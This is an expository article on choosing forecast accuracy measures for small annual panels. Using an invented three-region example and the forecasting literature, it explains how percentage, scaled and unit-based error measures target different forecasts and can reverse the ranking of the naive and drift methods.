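# Choosing forecast accuracy measures for small annual panels: percentage errors, scaled errors and how they change the ranking of models

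## What a small annual panel is and how forecasts on it are scored

A small annual panel is a data set with one figure a year for each of a handful of places, covering somewhere between 5 and 30 years. An education ministry that forecasts enrolment by district, or a tourist board that forecasts arrivals by country, may have only this much data for comparing forecasting methods. To compare them, forecasters use an accuracy measure, which condenses the gaps between a set of forecasts and the values that later occurred into one number.

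On a panel like this, which of two methods forecasts better can depend on the accuracy measure, even when both forecast the same places for the same years. A miss of 50 in a region of a thousand people and a miss of 30 in a region of ten carry different weights under different measures. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, assume that accuracy measures will rank methods differently, and add that the ranking can also change with the years tested. When they dropped the last year from each of 645 yearly series, two closely matched methods changed places on one of their measures.

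This leaves room for picking a measure after seeing the scores. Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2013), in *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting*, warn of this temptation in research on spare-parts demand. There is also no standard measure to use by default. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, advised against every measure used in two leading forecasting competitions, arguing that each can become infinite or undefined on ordinary data, and proposed a new one. Sixteen years later, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, still found no generally accepted standard for every situation. The choice therefore has to depend on the data, and yearly data have some peculiarities.

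### What yearly data are like

A panel follows several units, such as regions, countries or products, over the same years, and each unit has its own series of figures. Most of what forecasters know about yearly series comes from competitions, in which the organisers hold back the last observations of many series, collect forecasts of them and score the entries. The M3 competition (Makridakis and Hibon, 2000) had 3,003 series, 645 of them yearly. Its successor, M4, had 100,000, of which 23,000 were yearly. *The tourism forecasting competition* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2011) used 1,311 series from tourism bodies and academics, of which 518 were yearly.

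Yearly series are short. The yearly tourism series have a median of 27 observations and a minimum of 11. The last four years of each were used for testing, which left seven years for fitting a forecast to the shortest. In M4, the shortest yearly series has 13 observations before the six years that the organisers held back. The longest has 835, more than any set of regional statistics will have. Hewamalage and colleagues list a very short history among the characteristics that make a series hard to forecast and evaluate. One reason is that, with six or seven observations, a single unusual year can change every quantity a forecaster estimates from them.

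Most yearly series also have a trend. Castle and colleagues found that the yearly M4 series are highly persistent, with each value close to the one before, and that their growth rates are mostly stable apart from occasional large shocks. They simulated the main features of these data with series that grow by about 3% a year on average, plus ordinary noise. In about one year in a hundred, there is an extra shock more than five times the size of the usual noise.

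Suppose a shock has a one-in-a-hundred chance of hitting a given unit in a given year. With three units and two test years, there are six chances for a shock to occur, so if shocks are independent, the probability of at least one during the test is about 6%. Real shocks are often not independent. Hewamalage and colleagues give COVID-19 and a collapse of the world economy as examples of events that can hit all the series in a data set at once. If every shock were shared in this way, the probability of one in the two test years would fall to about 2%, but it would distort the errors of all three units together, so the units would not provide three separate tests of a method.

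Shared shocks also make it important to cut off every series at the same year. If one region's data run to 2020 and another's stop at 2018, a method that learns from all regions can pick up the 2020 shock from the first and use it to forecast the second. The M3 and M4 competitions are exposed to this problem because their series cover different, undisclosed periods. For the same reason, they provide good evidence about individual yearly series but weaker evidence about panels, whose units are observed over the same years.

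Yearly data are simpler than monthly or quarterly data in one respect, because they have no seasonality. The M4 benchmark methods tested each quarterly and monthly series for a seasonal pattern and adjusted for any seasonality before forecasting. Yearly data don't need this step, and last year's value is the natural point of comparison.

### Training years, test years and the forecast origin

The running example is an invented panel of three regions with eight years of data.

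| Region | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 (test) | Year 8 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1000 | 1040 | 1080 | 1110 | 1160 | 1200 | 1250 | 1290 |
| B | 20 | 26 | 18 | 30 | 24 | 40 | 10 | 8 |
| C | 50 | 51 | 52 | 53 | 54 | 55 | 52 | 50 |

Region A is large and keeps growing. Region B is small and erratic, and it collapses just after its best year. Region C grows by one a year and then declines. The panel is deliberately difficult, so it can show how a measure may behave but not how often that happens in practice.

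Years 1 to 6 are the training years, which a forecaster may use to build the forecast, and years 7 and 8 are the test years, used only to score it. The lecture slides *Evaluating forecast accuracy* state that the test data must play no part in developing the model or calculating the forecasts, because a model with enough parameters can fit any training data perfectly and still forecast badly.

The forecast origin is the last year whose data a forecast may use, here year 6. The horizon is the number of years from the origin to the year being forecast, so the forecast for year 7 has a horizon of one and the forecast for year 8 a horizon of two. A fixed origin, as used here, is the simplest design, but it yields only one forecast per unit at each horizon, and the result may reflect peculiarities of those years. With a rolling origin, the forecaster instead moves the origin forward a year at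 a time and makes new forecasts from each one.

Region B shows how much the origin matters. A no-change forecast for year 8 made in year 6 is 40, which is off by 32. The same rule applied in year 7 gives 10, which is off by 2. The origin can matter as much in real series. In one of the yearly tourism series, the figure drops from 172,654 in 2002 to 116,966 in 2003, the last training year, and recovers to 169,661 in 2004. A no-change forecast for 2004 made in 2003 is off by 52,695, while one made in 2002 would have been off by only 2,993, despite being for a year further ahead.

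### The naive and drift forecasts

Two very simple methods are enough to show how measures disagree. The naive forecast repeats the last observed value for every future year. The drift forecast starts from the same value and adds the average past yearly change for each year ahead. Write y(t) for the value in year t, T for the forecast origin and h for the horizon. The forecasts for year T + h are then:

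- Naive: y(T)
- Drift: y(T) + h × (y(T) − y(1)) / (T − 1)

The drift formula contains only the first and last training values because the values in between cancel when the changes are added up. The slides *The forecasters' toolbox* describe the method as equivalent to drawing a straight line through the first and last observations and extending it.

This is a weakness on a short series. Region B rises from 20 to 40 over five yearly steps, so the average change is 4. If the training years had ended in year 5, at 24, the average would have been 1. One additional observation quadruples the estimated trend and raises the naive forecast from 24 to 40.

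The naive and drift forecasts are both serious benchmarks. If a series is a random walk, meaning that each year's change is pure noise around zero, the naive forecast is the best possible in theory. Hewamalage and colleagues tested it on daily exchange rates that researchers had used to promote a neural network called Autoformer. The naive forecast had the smaller error at all four horizons, while the network needed hours of computing on an ordinary processor. For yearly series with growth, allowing for the trend usually helps, but the best allowance is often smaller than the full average change. Castle and colleagues recommend damping trends, and one of their proposed methods adds half the average past change, whereas the drift forecast adds all of it. Many good simple forecasts of yearly data therefore lie between the naive and drift forecasts.

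In the example panel, the average yearly change is 200/5 = 40 in region A, 20/5 = 4 in region B and 5/5 = 1 in region C. The naive forecast for both year 7 and year 8 is 1200 in A, 40 in B and 55 in C. The drift forecasts for the two years are 1240 and 1280 in A, 44 and 48 in B, and 56 and 57 in C.

### Forecast errors

The forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast, so it is positive when the forecast was too low and negative when it was too high. The textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* explains that "error" here means the unpredictable part of an observation, not a mistake. That is not quite accurate for weak methods, whose errors also include whatever a better method would have predicted.

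Errors in the test years differ from residuals, which are the gaps between a fitted model and its own training data. In region A, the fitted value of the drift model for year 3 is the year 2 value plus the average change, 1040 + 40 = 1080, which matches the actual value. But the average change of 40 depends on the value in year 6, which nobody knew in year 2. The residuals in region A average 4 in absolute size over the five training years that have a fitted value, while the drift forecast misses by 10 in each test year.

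The next table gives the forecasts for all three regions with their absolute errors, that is, the errors without their signs.

| Region | Year | Actual | Naive forecast | Naive absolute error | Drift forecast | Drift absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1250 | 1200 | 50 | 1240 | 10 |
| A | 8 | 1290 | 1200 | 90 | 1280 | 10 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 40 | 30 | 44 | 34 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 40 | 32 | 48 | 40 |
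| C | 7 | 52 | 55 | 3 | 56 | 4 |
| C | 8 | 50 | 55 | 5 | 57 | 7 |

In region A both methods forecast too low in both years, and in regions B and C both forecast too high. The sizes of the errors are hard to compare across rows. The naive error of 50 in region A is 4% of the actual value, while the error of 30 in region B is 300% of the actual value. Hewamalage and colleagues give the example of an average error of 10, which is presumably quite good for a series that averages 1000 and very bad for one that averages 1.

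### Four families of measure

The families differ in what, if anything, they divide the errors by.

- Measures in original units average the errors as they stand, in people, tonnes or dollars; the usual ones are the mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE).
- Percentage measures divide the errors by the actual values, or by a mixture of actual and forecast values; MAPE, sMAPE and WAPE belong here.
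- Scaled measures divide the errors by the typical size of past changes in the same unit, which they take from the training years; the best known is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), the measure that Hyndman and Koehler proposed.
- Relative measures divide a method's error by the error of a benchmark, often the naive forecast, on the same unit and the same test years.

The borders between families of accuracy measures are a matter of convention. Prestwich and colleagues count five families, because they separate measures that divide each error by the benchmark's error from measures that divide one average by another. They also place WAPE, the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the actual values, among the scaled measures, although it can be read as a percentage.

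MAE and RMSE can rank forecasts differently even though neither scales the errors. The median of the possible outcomes minimises expected absolute error, while their mean minimises expected squared error. The median and mean can be quite different for a unit like region B, which has many low years and an occasional high one.

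## First decide what the forecast should aim at: the mean, the median or something lower

A forecast for next year is a single number, but next year's figure could take many values. Forecasters call these possible values and their probabilities the predictive distribution. Even someone who knew this distribution exactly would have to choose which number to report, and the best choice depends on the accuracy measure. The best forecast is the mean for squared error, the median for absolute error, and usually something lower than either for absolute percentage error.

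### Why each measure has a different best forecast

Write Y for the future value and x for the forecast. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

E(Y − x)² = Var(Y) + (E(Y) − x)²

The expected squared error of a forecast x is Var(Y) + (E(Y) − x)². The forecast does not affect the variance, so the expected squared error is smallest when the second term is zero, which happens when x is the mean, E(Y). The same forecast minimises the square root of the expected squared error.

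The median minimizes expected absolute error. If the forecaster raises the forecast x by a small amount d, the error grows by d when the outcome is below x and shrinks by d when it is above. Raising x therefore reduces the expected error as long as the outcome is more likely to be above x than below it, and stops doing so at the median, where the two are equally likely. MASE divides all of a unit's errors by a fixed number, which doesn't change the best forecast, so it also targets the median.

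Absolute percentage error divides each error by the outcome y, so raising the forecast x by a small amount d adds d/y to the error when the outcome is below x and subtracts d/y when it is above. If we weight each outcome's probability by 1/y, the best forecast has half of the total weight on each side. It is therefore the median of a distribution with density proportional to f(y)/y, where f is the original density. This distribution gives small outcomes more weight, so its median is never above the ordinary one and, as *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* (2021) notes, is sometimes much lower.

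A fair die illustrates the reweighting. The weights of the six faces are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6, which add up to 2.45, and the running total passes half of that at the second face. The forecast with the lowest expected MAPE is therefore 2, although the average roll is 3.5. The textbook chapter *Error measures* gives an expected MAPE of 52% for a forecast of 2 and 71% for a forecast of 3.5.

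### Two worked examples

*Forecast Error Measures* (Davydenko and Fildes, 2016) repeats an example from Kolassa and Schütz in which every value between 10 and 50 is equally likely. The mean and the median are both 30. The MAPE target is the median after weighting each value y by 1/y. The weight between 10 and x is then proportional to ln(x/10), and the weight between x and 50 to ln(50/x). These are equal when x² = 10 × 50, so the MAPE target is √500, or about 22.4. A forecast of 22.4 has an expected MAPE of 38.2%, against 44.1% for a forecast of 30, but its expected absolute error is 11.5 instead of 10. The MAPE target can therefore differ from the mean and the median even when the distribution is symmetric.

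Yearly figures that grow by percentages often look more like a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the outcome is normal. Take a median of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.3 for the logarithm (call it σ), so that about two-thirds of outcomes lie between 74 and 135. The three targets are then:

- Mean: 100 × exp(σ²/2) = 104.6
- Median: 100
- MAPE target: 100 × exp(−σ²) = 91.4

The last formula holds because reweighting a lognormal distribution by 1/y leaves it lognormal with the same σ but lowers the mean of its logarithm by σ². The formula also gives the original distribution's mode, its most likely value. *What Is the Best Point Forecast?* (Rostami-Tabar, 2026) describes the MAPE target as approximately the mode for skewed distributions in general, but the two are equal only in special cases such as this one.

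If outcomes really follow this distribution, the three forecasts have the following expected scores.

| Forecast | RMSE | MAE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104.6 (mean) | 32.1 | 24.9 | 26.1% |
| 100 (median) | 32.4 | 24.7 | 24.7% |
| 91.4 (MAPE target) | 34.7 | 25.7 | 23.6% |

Each forecast scores best on the measure it targets, although all three use the same information about the future. Reporting the median instead of the mean raises the RMSE by only about 1%, while lowering the forecast from the mean to 91.4 cuts the MAPE by almost a tenth.

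### Stating the target before anyone forecasts

The standard statement of the problem is Tilmann Gneiting's *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009; journal version 2011). Gneiting simulated 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset price with many small values and a few very large ones. One forecaster, the "statistician", knew how the prices arose and always reported the true mean. An "optimist" always forecast 5 and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05.

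The statistician won easily on squared error, with 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist won on absolute error, with 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97, and won by a wide margin on percentage error. The statistician lost on these two measures because she reported the mean, which was the wrong target for them, not because she forecast badly. If she had known that the forecasts would be judged on absolute error, she could have reported the median, which is 0.455 times the mean in this simulation, and scored 0.86.

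Gneiting concludes that asking for "a forecast" and then scoring it with whatever measure is at hand is not meaningful. The organiser should either announce the measure in advance, so that forecasters can work out the best number to report, or ask for a particular summary, such as the mean, and score it with a measure that this summary minimises. Gneiting calls such a measure consistent for the summary. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of the epidemic from many teams, announced its measure in advance. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) states that the hub would use absolute error and that teams should therefore report medians.

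Kolassa's commentary on the M4 competition, *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020), applied the argument to forecasting competitions. Hewamalage and colleagues summarise it as saying that anyone who wants to use several measures should produce a separate forecast for each, and should fit the model with the measure that will later score it. *Probabilistic forecasting of heterogeneous consumer transaction-sales time series* (2018) produced separate forecasts of daily shop sales, reporting the median for absolute error and the reweighted median for MAPE.

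Hewamalage and colleagues object that the argument fails if users need the same forecast to do reasonably well on all the measures. This is common with yearly statistics, since a ministry usually publishes one enrolment forecast per district. The ministry can still say whether that figure is a mean or a median, and use the matching measure to choose between methods.

### When fitting and scoring use different measures

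The error minimised in fitting a forecasting method usually determines its target. Least squares estimates the mean, and minimising absolute errors estimates the median. In region B of the example panel, the five yearly changes in the training data are +6, −8, +12, −6 and +16. The constant change that fits them best by least squares is their mean, 4, as in the drift forecast. The best fit by absolute errors is their median, 6. The first method forecasts 44 for year 7 and the second forecasts 46, although both use the same data and assume a constant trend.

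With only five changes, this difference is mostly noise, since the standard error of the mean change is itself almost 5. With more data and a skewed outcome, the mismatch can determine which forecast ranks first. Modern Forecasting's *Are you sure you're precise?* (2019) gives an artificial example in which about 60% of the values are zero and the rest average about 30. It compares two constant forecasts on 50 test observations: the average of the earlier data and zero. The average had the lower mean squared error, 265 against 418, but zero had the lower MAE, 12.4 against 15.4. A constant forecast of zero would be useless for planning, but it minimises the expected absolute error on such data because more than half the values are zero.

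Logarithms create a less visible mismatch. Forecasters often take logs of a growing series, forecast the log and exponentiate the result. If the errors in logs are symmetric, the forecast of the log is both a mean and a median. Exponentiating keeps the possible outcomes in the same order, so the result is still a median, but it stretches high outcomes more than low ones, so the result falls below the mean. Davydenko and Fildes therefore describe such forecasts as optimal only under a loss proportional to the absolute error. In the lognormal example, a log model that is exactly right would forecast 100, which is 4.6 below the mean.

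The usual correction multiplies the forecast by exp(σ²/2), but σ is hard to estimate from a short series. Suppose a forecaster estimates it at 0.3 from five yearly changes in logs. If the changes are normal and independent, a 95% confidence interval for the true σ runs from about 0.18 to 0.86, so the correction could raise the forecast by anywhere from 1.6% to 45%. With so few observations, the correction can therefore make the forecast worse.

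Modern Forecasting argues that the measure should follow from the problem, however the models were fitted. This seems right, since a user who needs means has no reason to score on absolute errors just because one candidate minimises them. A mismatch between the fitting method and the measure is still worth reporting, because a method that loses narrowly may only have been fitted for another target. *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss* (2026) cites work by Patton showing that the choice of loss matters more when the model is wrong, as a straight-line trend through six observations probably is.

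### Choosing a target for yearly data

Budgets and totals call for means, because means add up. If ten regions each have the lognormal distribution above, the expected national total is 1,046, whether or not the regions move together. The ten medians add up to 1,000 and the ten MAPE targets to only 914, so a budget built from either would be too small on average. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) works through a more skewed case with two independent series, each with a mean of 2:

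| Target | Each series | Sum of the two forecasts | Best forecast of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Median | 1.678 | 3.356 | 3.672 |
| MAPE target | 0.693 | 1.386 | 2.674 |

Its advice is to score forecasts that have to add up with squared errors, or with absolute errors if the predictive distributions are symmetric.

The median is the better target when readers care about the typical miss in each region and a miss of 20 is twice as bad as a miss of 10, in either direction. It is also less sensitive than the mean to a remote chance of an extreme value. If readers want a figure that the outcome is equally likely to land above or below, that figure is the median by definition.

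Sometimes an error in one direction costs more than an equal error in the other. Suppose each missing school place costs three times as much as each empty one. Raising the forecast then lowers the expected cost until the outcome is three times as likely to fall below the forecast as above it. The best forecast is therefore the 75th percentile, which is 122 in the lognormal example. In general, if being one unit short costs a and being one unit over costs b, the best forecast is the a/(a + b) quantile. Forecasters score such forecasts with the pinball loss, which weights errors in each direction by these costs. MAE and RMSE are unsuitable here because they treat both directions alike.

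Uses that call for the MAPE target are harder to find. It would suit someone whose loss is proportional to the error as a percentage of the outcome. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* describes the forecasts that MAPE encourages as obscure and difficult to interpret. Few people who ask for a population forecast want one that is deliberately low.

### When the targets nearly coincide

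Some forecasters doubt that the choice of target matters much in practice. *Forecasting and loss functions* argues that a single forecast has too many uses for anyone to match the fitting loss to each, and that there is little evidence that matching would change comparisons between methods. In a large empirical test, *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (Koutsandreas and colleagues, 2021) found only small differences between measures in how they ranked methods on average. According to Hewamalage and colleagues, it also found that fitting with one measure and scoring with another made an insignificant difference to accuracy. In *Reconciliation of probabilistic forecasts with an application to wind power* (2018), reporting the median instead of the mean improved the MAE only slightly.

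This is good evidence that the target rarely matters for average ranks over many series. It is weaker evidence for a panel of three or ten units, where one skewed series can decide the result because there are few others to offset it.

The lognormal formulas give a rough idea of when the choice of target matters. With σ = 0.05, which is plausible for the population or enrolment of a large region one year ahead, the mean is about 0.1% above the median and the MAPE target about 0.25% below it. These gaps are small compared with forecast errors of several per cent. With σ = 0.5, the mean is 13% above the median and the MAPE target 22% below it.

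If yearly changes in logs are independent, σ grows with the square root of the horizon. With a yearly standard deviation of 0.1, it reaches 0.2 after four years and 0.3 after nine. A panel can therefore be safe to score on any of the three measures one year ahead but not ten years ahead.

Rare shocks in one direction are harder to allow for. A region's figure might normally vary by about 5% but have a one-in-twenty chance each year of halving, for example because its main employer might close. That risk lowers the mean by about 2.5% and hardly moves the median. But about three-quarters of six-year training periods would contain no such loss, so the data would look symmetric.

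## Errors in original units: when the largest unit decides the result

MAE and RMSE are easy to interpret for a single region because they keep the units of the data. When a forecaster pools regions of different sizes, the region with the largest errors, which is often the biggest region, can by itself determine which model ranks best.

### MAE and RMSE for one unit and for a panel

Write e(i,t) for the forecast error in unit i and test year t, n for the number of test years and N for the number of units. For one unit, the sums run over its test years:

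- MAE(i) = (1/n) × Σ |e(i,t)|
- RMSE(i) = √[(1/n) × Σ e(i,t)²]

The pooled versions sum over all units and all test years:

- Pooled MAE = (1/(N × n)) × Σ |e(i,t)|
- Pooled RMSE = √[(1/(N × n)) × Σ e(i,t)²]

If every unit has the same number of test years, the pooled MAE is the average of the unit MAEs. This does not hold for RMSE, because pooling averages the squared errors across units before taking the square root. For the naive forecast in the example panel, the pooled RMSE is 45.7 and the average of the three regions' RMSEs is 36.0, so readers need to know which one a report uses.

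The next table adds up the errors of the example panel over the two test years.

| Region | Naive, absolute errors | Drift, absolute errors | Naive, squared errors | Drift, squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 20 | 10,600 | 200 |
| B | 62 | 74 | 1,924 | 2,756 |
| C | 8 | 11 | 34 | 65 |
| Total | 210 | 105 | 12,558 | 3,021 |

Over the six forecasts, the pooled MAE is 35.0 for the naive forecast and 17.5 for drift, and the pooled RMSEs are 45.7 and 22.4. Drift has much lower error on both measures, although the naive forecast is closer in two of the three regions. Region A accounts for 140 of the naive forecast's 210 units of absolute error. Drift reduces the error there by 120 units and adds only 15 in regions B and C combined.

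Squaring the errors raises region A's share of the naive forecast's total from 67% to 84%. If one region is k times as large as another and a method has the same percentage error in both, the larger region contributes k times as much absolute error but k² times as much squared error. Region A is about 25 times the size of region C, so with equal percentage errors it would count about 25 times as much in the MAE and about 620 times as much in the squared errors.

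A single observation can have the same effect within one series. The textbook chapter *Error measures* compares two forecasts of a series that alternates between 10 and 12 for ten months. The first forecast is always 11, and the second is always half a unit too low. The second has both the lower MAE and the lower mean squared error. If one of the 10s turns out to be 20 and the forecasts stay the same, the second still has the lower MAE, 1.5 against 1.8, but its mean squared error is now higher, 11.25 against 9.

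Squaring gives extra weight to the largest errors, which may not come from the largest unit. If region A's values and forecasts were a fifth of their size, the largest errors would be in region B, where the naive forecast is better. Drift would still have the lower pooled MAE (14.8 against 16.3), but the naive forecast would have the lower RMSE (19.9 against 21.7).

### The objection to averaging across scales

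Hyndman and Koehler object to MAE and RMSE because both are scale-dependent and so cannot be compared or averaged across series of different size. *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a section of a textbook that Hyndman co-wrote, applies this objection to series in different units and accepts the MAE for several series in the same units. The example panel has the same units throughout if the figures for all three regions are counts of people, but region A still determines the result.

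Changing one region's unit of measurement can change which model has the lower pooled MAE. If region A's statistical office published its figures in thousands, its naive errors would be 0.05 and 0.09. The pooled MAE would then be 11.7 for the naive forecast and 14.2 for drift, so the naive forecast would rank ahead of drift even though the forecasts were the same.

Forecasters were already arguing about this in the 1980s, over the first M competition. Armstrong and Lusk (1983), in *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)*, describe it as a comparison of 21 methods on, in general, 1,001 economic time series. Zellner (1986), in *A tale of forecasting 1001 series*, claimed that the Bayesian method was the most accurate because it had the lowest RMSE. Davydenko and Fildes report that Zellner held that forecasters should evaluate forecasts by the criterion they optimised,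 and Bayesian forecasts usually minimise expected squared error.

Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, report that Chris Chatfield re-examined the data in 1988 and showed that five of the 1,001 series dominated the RMSE rankings, while the other 996 had little influence. *Forecasting and loss functions* (1988), by Robert Fildes and Makridakis, also attributed good performance on mean squared error to a few series and to the effects of scale. Zellner's principle does not resolve this problem, because it supports squared error as the loss for each series but does not justify adding squared dollars to squared tonnes.

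Chatfield returned to the subject in a commentary printed with Armstrong and Collopy (1992), *Generalization and Communication Issues in the Use of Error Measures*. He considered mean squared error perfectly reasonable for a single series but "disastrous" when raw values were averaged across series, and he advised readers to disregard the competition's results for that measure. He held that multiplying one series by a constant, as when converting pounds to dollars, should not affect the overall comparison.

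Armstrong and Collopy also tested how stable the RMSE rankings were. They divided 90 yearly series from the competition into five groups of 18 and ranked 11 methods in each group. For forecasts one year ahead, the average correlation between the groups' rankings was 0.26 with RMSE, 0.49 with MAPE and 0.82 with the share of series on which a method beat the naive forecast. The RMSE ranking in one group therefore predicted little about the ranking in another. For forecasts six years ahead, the correlation was higher with RMSE (0.54) than with MAPE (0.30).

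They also calculated that RMSE would need 170 series to match what the share of wins achieved with 18. This figure deserves less weight than the correlations, because they entered the number of series into a formula that tests a rank correlation. The significance of a rank correlation depends on the number of items ranked, which here is 11 methods.

Mean squared error has another weakness, which applies even to a single unit. In *On the limitations of comparing mean squared forecast errors*, Clements and Hendry (1993) pointed out that rankings can change when forecasters transform the data in ways that leave a linear model equivalent. Suppose one forecast is 3 too low in both test years, while another is 2 too low in the first and 2 too high in the second. The second forecast has the lower RMSE for the level of the series, 2 against 3. For the yearly changes, the first forecast's errors are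 3 and 0 and the second's are 2 and −4, so the first has the lower RMSE, 2.1 against 3.2. The ranking by MAE also reverses. Clements and Hendry proposed a measure that avoids such reversals. Armstrong and Fildes replied in *On the Selection of Error Measures for Comparisons Among Forecasting Methods* (1995) that this property was only one criterion among several, and that the supporting simulation had no obvious relation to real data. For a panel, the practical answer is to decide whether users need the level or the yearly change, and to score that.

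Taking logarithms removes the dependence on scale. Stephen Taylor, another of the 1992 commentators, described this as standard in finance, where researchers compute the RMSE on the logs of prices. This is close to using squared percentage errors. In the example panel, the RMSE of the logs is 0.87 for the naive forecast and 0.95 for drift, which reverses their ranking. But the result still depends on one region, because region B, the smallest in the test years, now accounts for more than 99% of the squared error for both methods.

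### When large units should count for more

The objection to pooling assumes that every unit is equally important, but the people using the forecasts often don't think so. If a ministry pays the same amount for each pupil, an error of 50 pupils costs the same in a large district as in a small one, so the pooled MAE weights it correctly. Armstrong and Collopy criticize RMSE but concede that it describes errors in terms relatively useful to decision makers. They note that losses in inventory control depend on dollars of extra stock or lost sales, not on percentages. Similarly, *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) leaves out revenue weights because a car maker plans production by volume.

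The weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) expresses the pooled error as a share of the total:

WAPE = Σ |e(i,t)| / Σ y(i,t)

The actual values in the example panel add up to 2,660, so the WAPE is 210/2,660 = 7.9% for the naive forecast and 105/2,660 = 3.9% for drift. WAPE divides every method's total error by the same number, so it always ranks methods as the pooled MAE does. It helps readers judge whether an error is large, but it does not reduce region A's influence.

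Each absolute error equals the actual value times the absolute percentage error, so WAPE is an average of absolute percentage errors weighted by the actual values. Region A has 95.5% of the weight, region C 3.8% and region B 0.7%. *Error measures* notes that other weights are possible, such as a product's cost or profit margin. A ministry could weight by cost per pupil if that differs between districts.

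Some reports calculate a WAPE for each unit and then average the results. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a drug sales forecasting system, warns that this is a different statistic from the pooled WAPE. In the example panel, the averages are 119% for the naive forecast and 141% for drift, so the naive forecast wins, which reverses the pooled result. The reversal comes from Region B, where the errors are several times the actual values. If a report gives only "WAPE", readers therefore can't tell which statistic it used, and the choice can change which forecast wins.

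If the decision concerns only the national total, even the pooled MAE is not quite right, because it counts regional errors in full even when they cancel out in the total. In year 7 the naive forecast is 50 too low in region A but 33 too high in regions B and C together, so it misses the total by only 17, while drift misses it by 28. In year 8 the naive forecast misses by 53 and drift by 37. The average miss is 35 for the naive forecast and 32.5 for drift, so drift's lead is much narrower than under the pooled MAE.

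The right score depends on whether the organisation can move resources between regions after the forecast. A finance ministry with one national budget can use a surplus in region B to cover a shortfall in region A, so it should score the forecast of the national total. An education ministry cannot move classrooms once they are built, so it should use the pooled MAE, which counts both empty classrooms and missing ones.

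### Dividing the MAE by the mean of the series

Dividing a unit's MAE by the average level of its series makes it comparable across units. Kolassa and Schütz (2007), in *Advantages of the MAD/Mean Ratio over the MAPE*, recommend this ratio for products with intermittent demand (MAD, the mean absolute deviation, is another name for the MAE). They interpret it as a weighted mean of absolute percentage errors. They say that, unlike MAPE, it works for series with zero or near-zero demand and does not bias the choice of method.

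The mean can come from the test years or the training years. If it comes from the test years, the ratio is the unit's own WAPE. The denominator then depends on the outcome being forecast, which is a drawback on a small panel. With only one test year, the ratio is that year's absolute percentage error, so it favors the same low forecasts as MAPE. More test years weaken this effect because their average varies less.

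The training mean is fixed before the test begins, but it is a poor scale for errors when a series has a trend. Modern Forecasting warns that the mean can change dramatically as new data arrive. Suppose a series grows by 3% a year and a forecast misses by 5% of the last training value. With six training years, the error is 5.4% of the training mean. With 30 years, it is 7.4%, because the older, lower values pull the mean down. Two regions with identical recent data and errors would therefore get different scores if one had a longer training history.

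In region B, the choice of mean matters far more. The naive forecast's MAE of 31 is 118% of the training mean (26.3) but 344% of the test mean (9). Both versions rank the two methods the same way within the region, since the methods share a denominator. In an average over regions, however, the denominator determines how much each region counts. The ratio is most useful for series that fluctuate around a stable level, which few yearly series do. Even for such series, a few extreme values can dominate an average of these ratios, as Davydenko and Fildes found with monthly product sales.

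### What to report and when to pool

Reporting errors separately for each series, in original units, avoids the weighting problem. The MAEs of the naive and drift forecasts are 70 and 10 in region A, 31 and 37 in region B, and 4 and 5.5 in region C. With only a few series, these numbers fit in a small table, and a reader responsible for region C can see that the naive forecast did better there. *Phorecaster365* also recommends reporting the average signed error by series and by horizon, because opposite errors in different regions can cancel in an overall average.

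Sometimes the quantity of interest is a rate, such as unemployment as a share of the workforce or health spending per head. Forecasters should then score the rate itself, which puts large and small regions on a similar scale. If they forecast a count and divide it by a population forecast, the error in the rate also includes the error in the population forecast, so they should use the same population figures for every method.

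Rates fluctuate more in small populations, so a pooled MAE of death rates could depend mostly on the smallest places. If 1% of people die each year and the deaths are independent, the death rate varies from year to year by about 0.3 percentage points in a town of 1,000 and about 0.03 in a city of 100,000.

Pooling errors in original units is right when larger units should count for more, as when the cost per person is the same everywhere. Anyone who pools for this reason should say so before seeing the scores and also report the result without the largest unit. In the example panel without region A, the naive forecast has the lower pooled MAE, 17.5 against 21.25.

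## Percentage errors: small values, asymmetry and flattering scores

Percentage errors divide each error by the actual value, which puts a region of a thousand people and a region of ten on the same scale. This keeps the largest region from dominating the result because of its size, but on a small annual panel the smallest region often dominates instead. This and several other faults of percentage measures arise because the denominator is the outcome itself, which can be tiny, zero or negative.

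### MAPE, its median version and sMAPE

For one unit in one test year, the absolute percentage error is 100 × |y − f| / |y|, where y is the actual value and f is the forecast.

- MAPE, the mean absolute percentage error, is the average of these errors over all units and test years.
- MdAPE, the median absolute percentage error, is their median.
- sMAPE, the "symmetric" MAPE, is the average of 100 × |y − f| / ((|y| + |f|)/2), which has the average of the actual value and the forecast in the denominator.

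In year 8 of the example panel, the naive forecast for region B is 40 and the actual value is 8. The absolute percentage error is 32/8 = 400%, while the sMAPE term is 32/24 = 133%. Unlike WAPE, MAPE divides each error by that year's actual value, so a year with 8 people counts as much as a year with 1,290.

### Zeros and undefined values

In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler began their case against the existing measures with three real series: series N0472 from the M3 competition, monthly log returns on Walt Disney shares, and monthly sales of a lubricant sold in large containers. They applied four simple methods to each: the historical mean, the naive forecast, simple exponential smoothing (an average that gives recent values more weight) and Holt's method, which adds a trend to the smoothing. They scored one-step forecasts within the fitting period and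 forecasts of a hold-out period made using only data from the fitting period.

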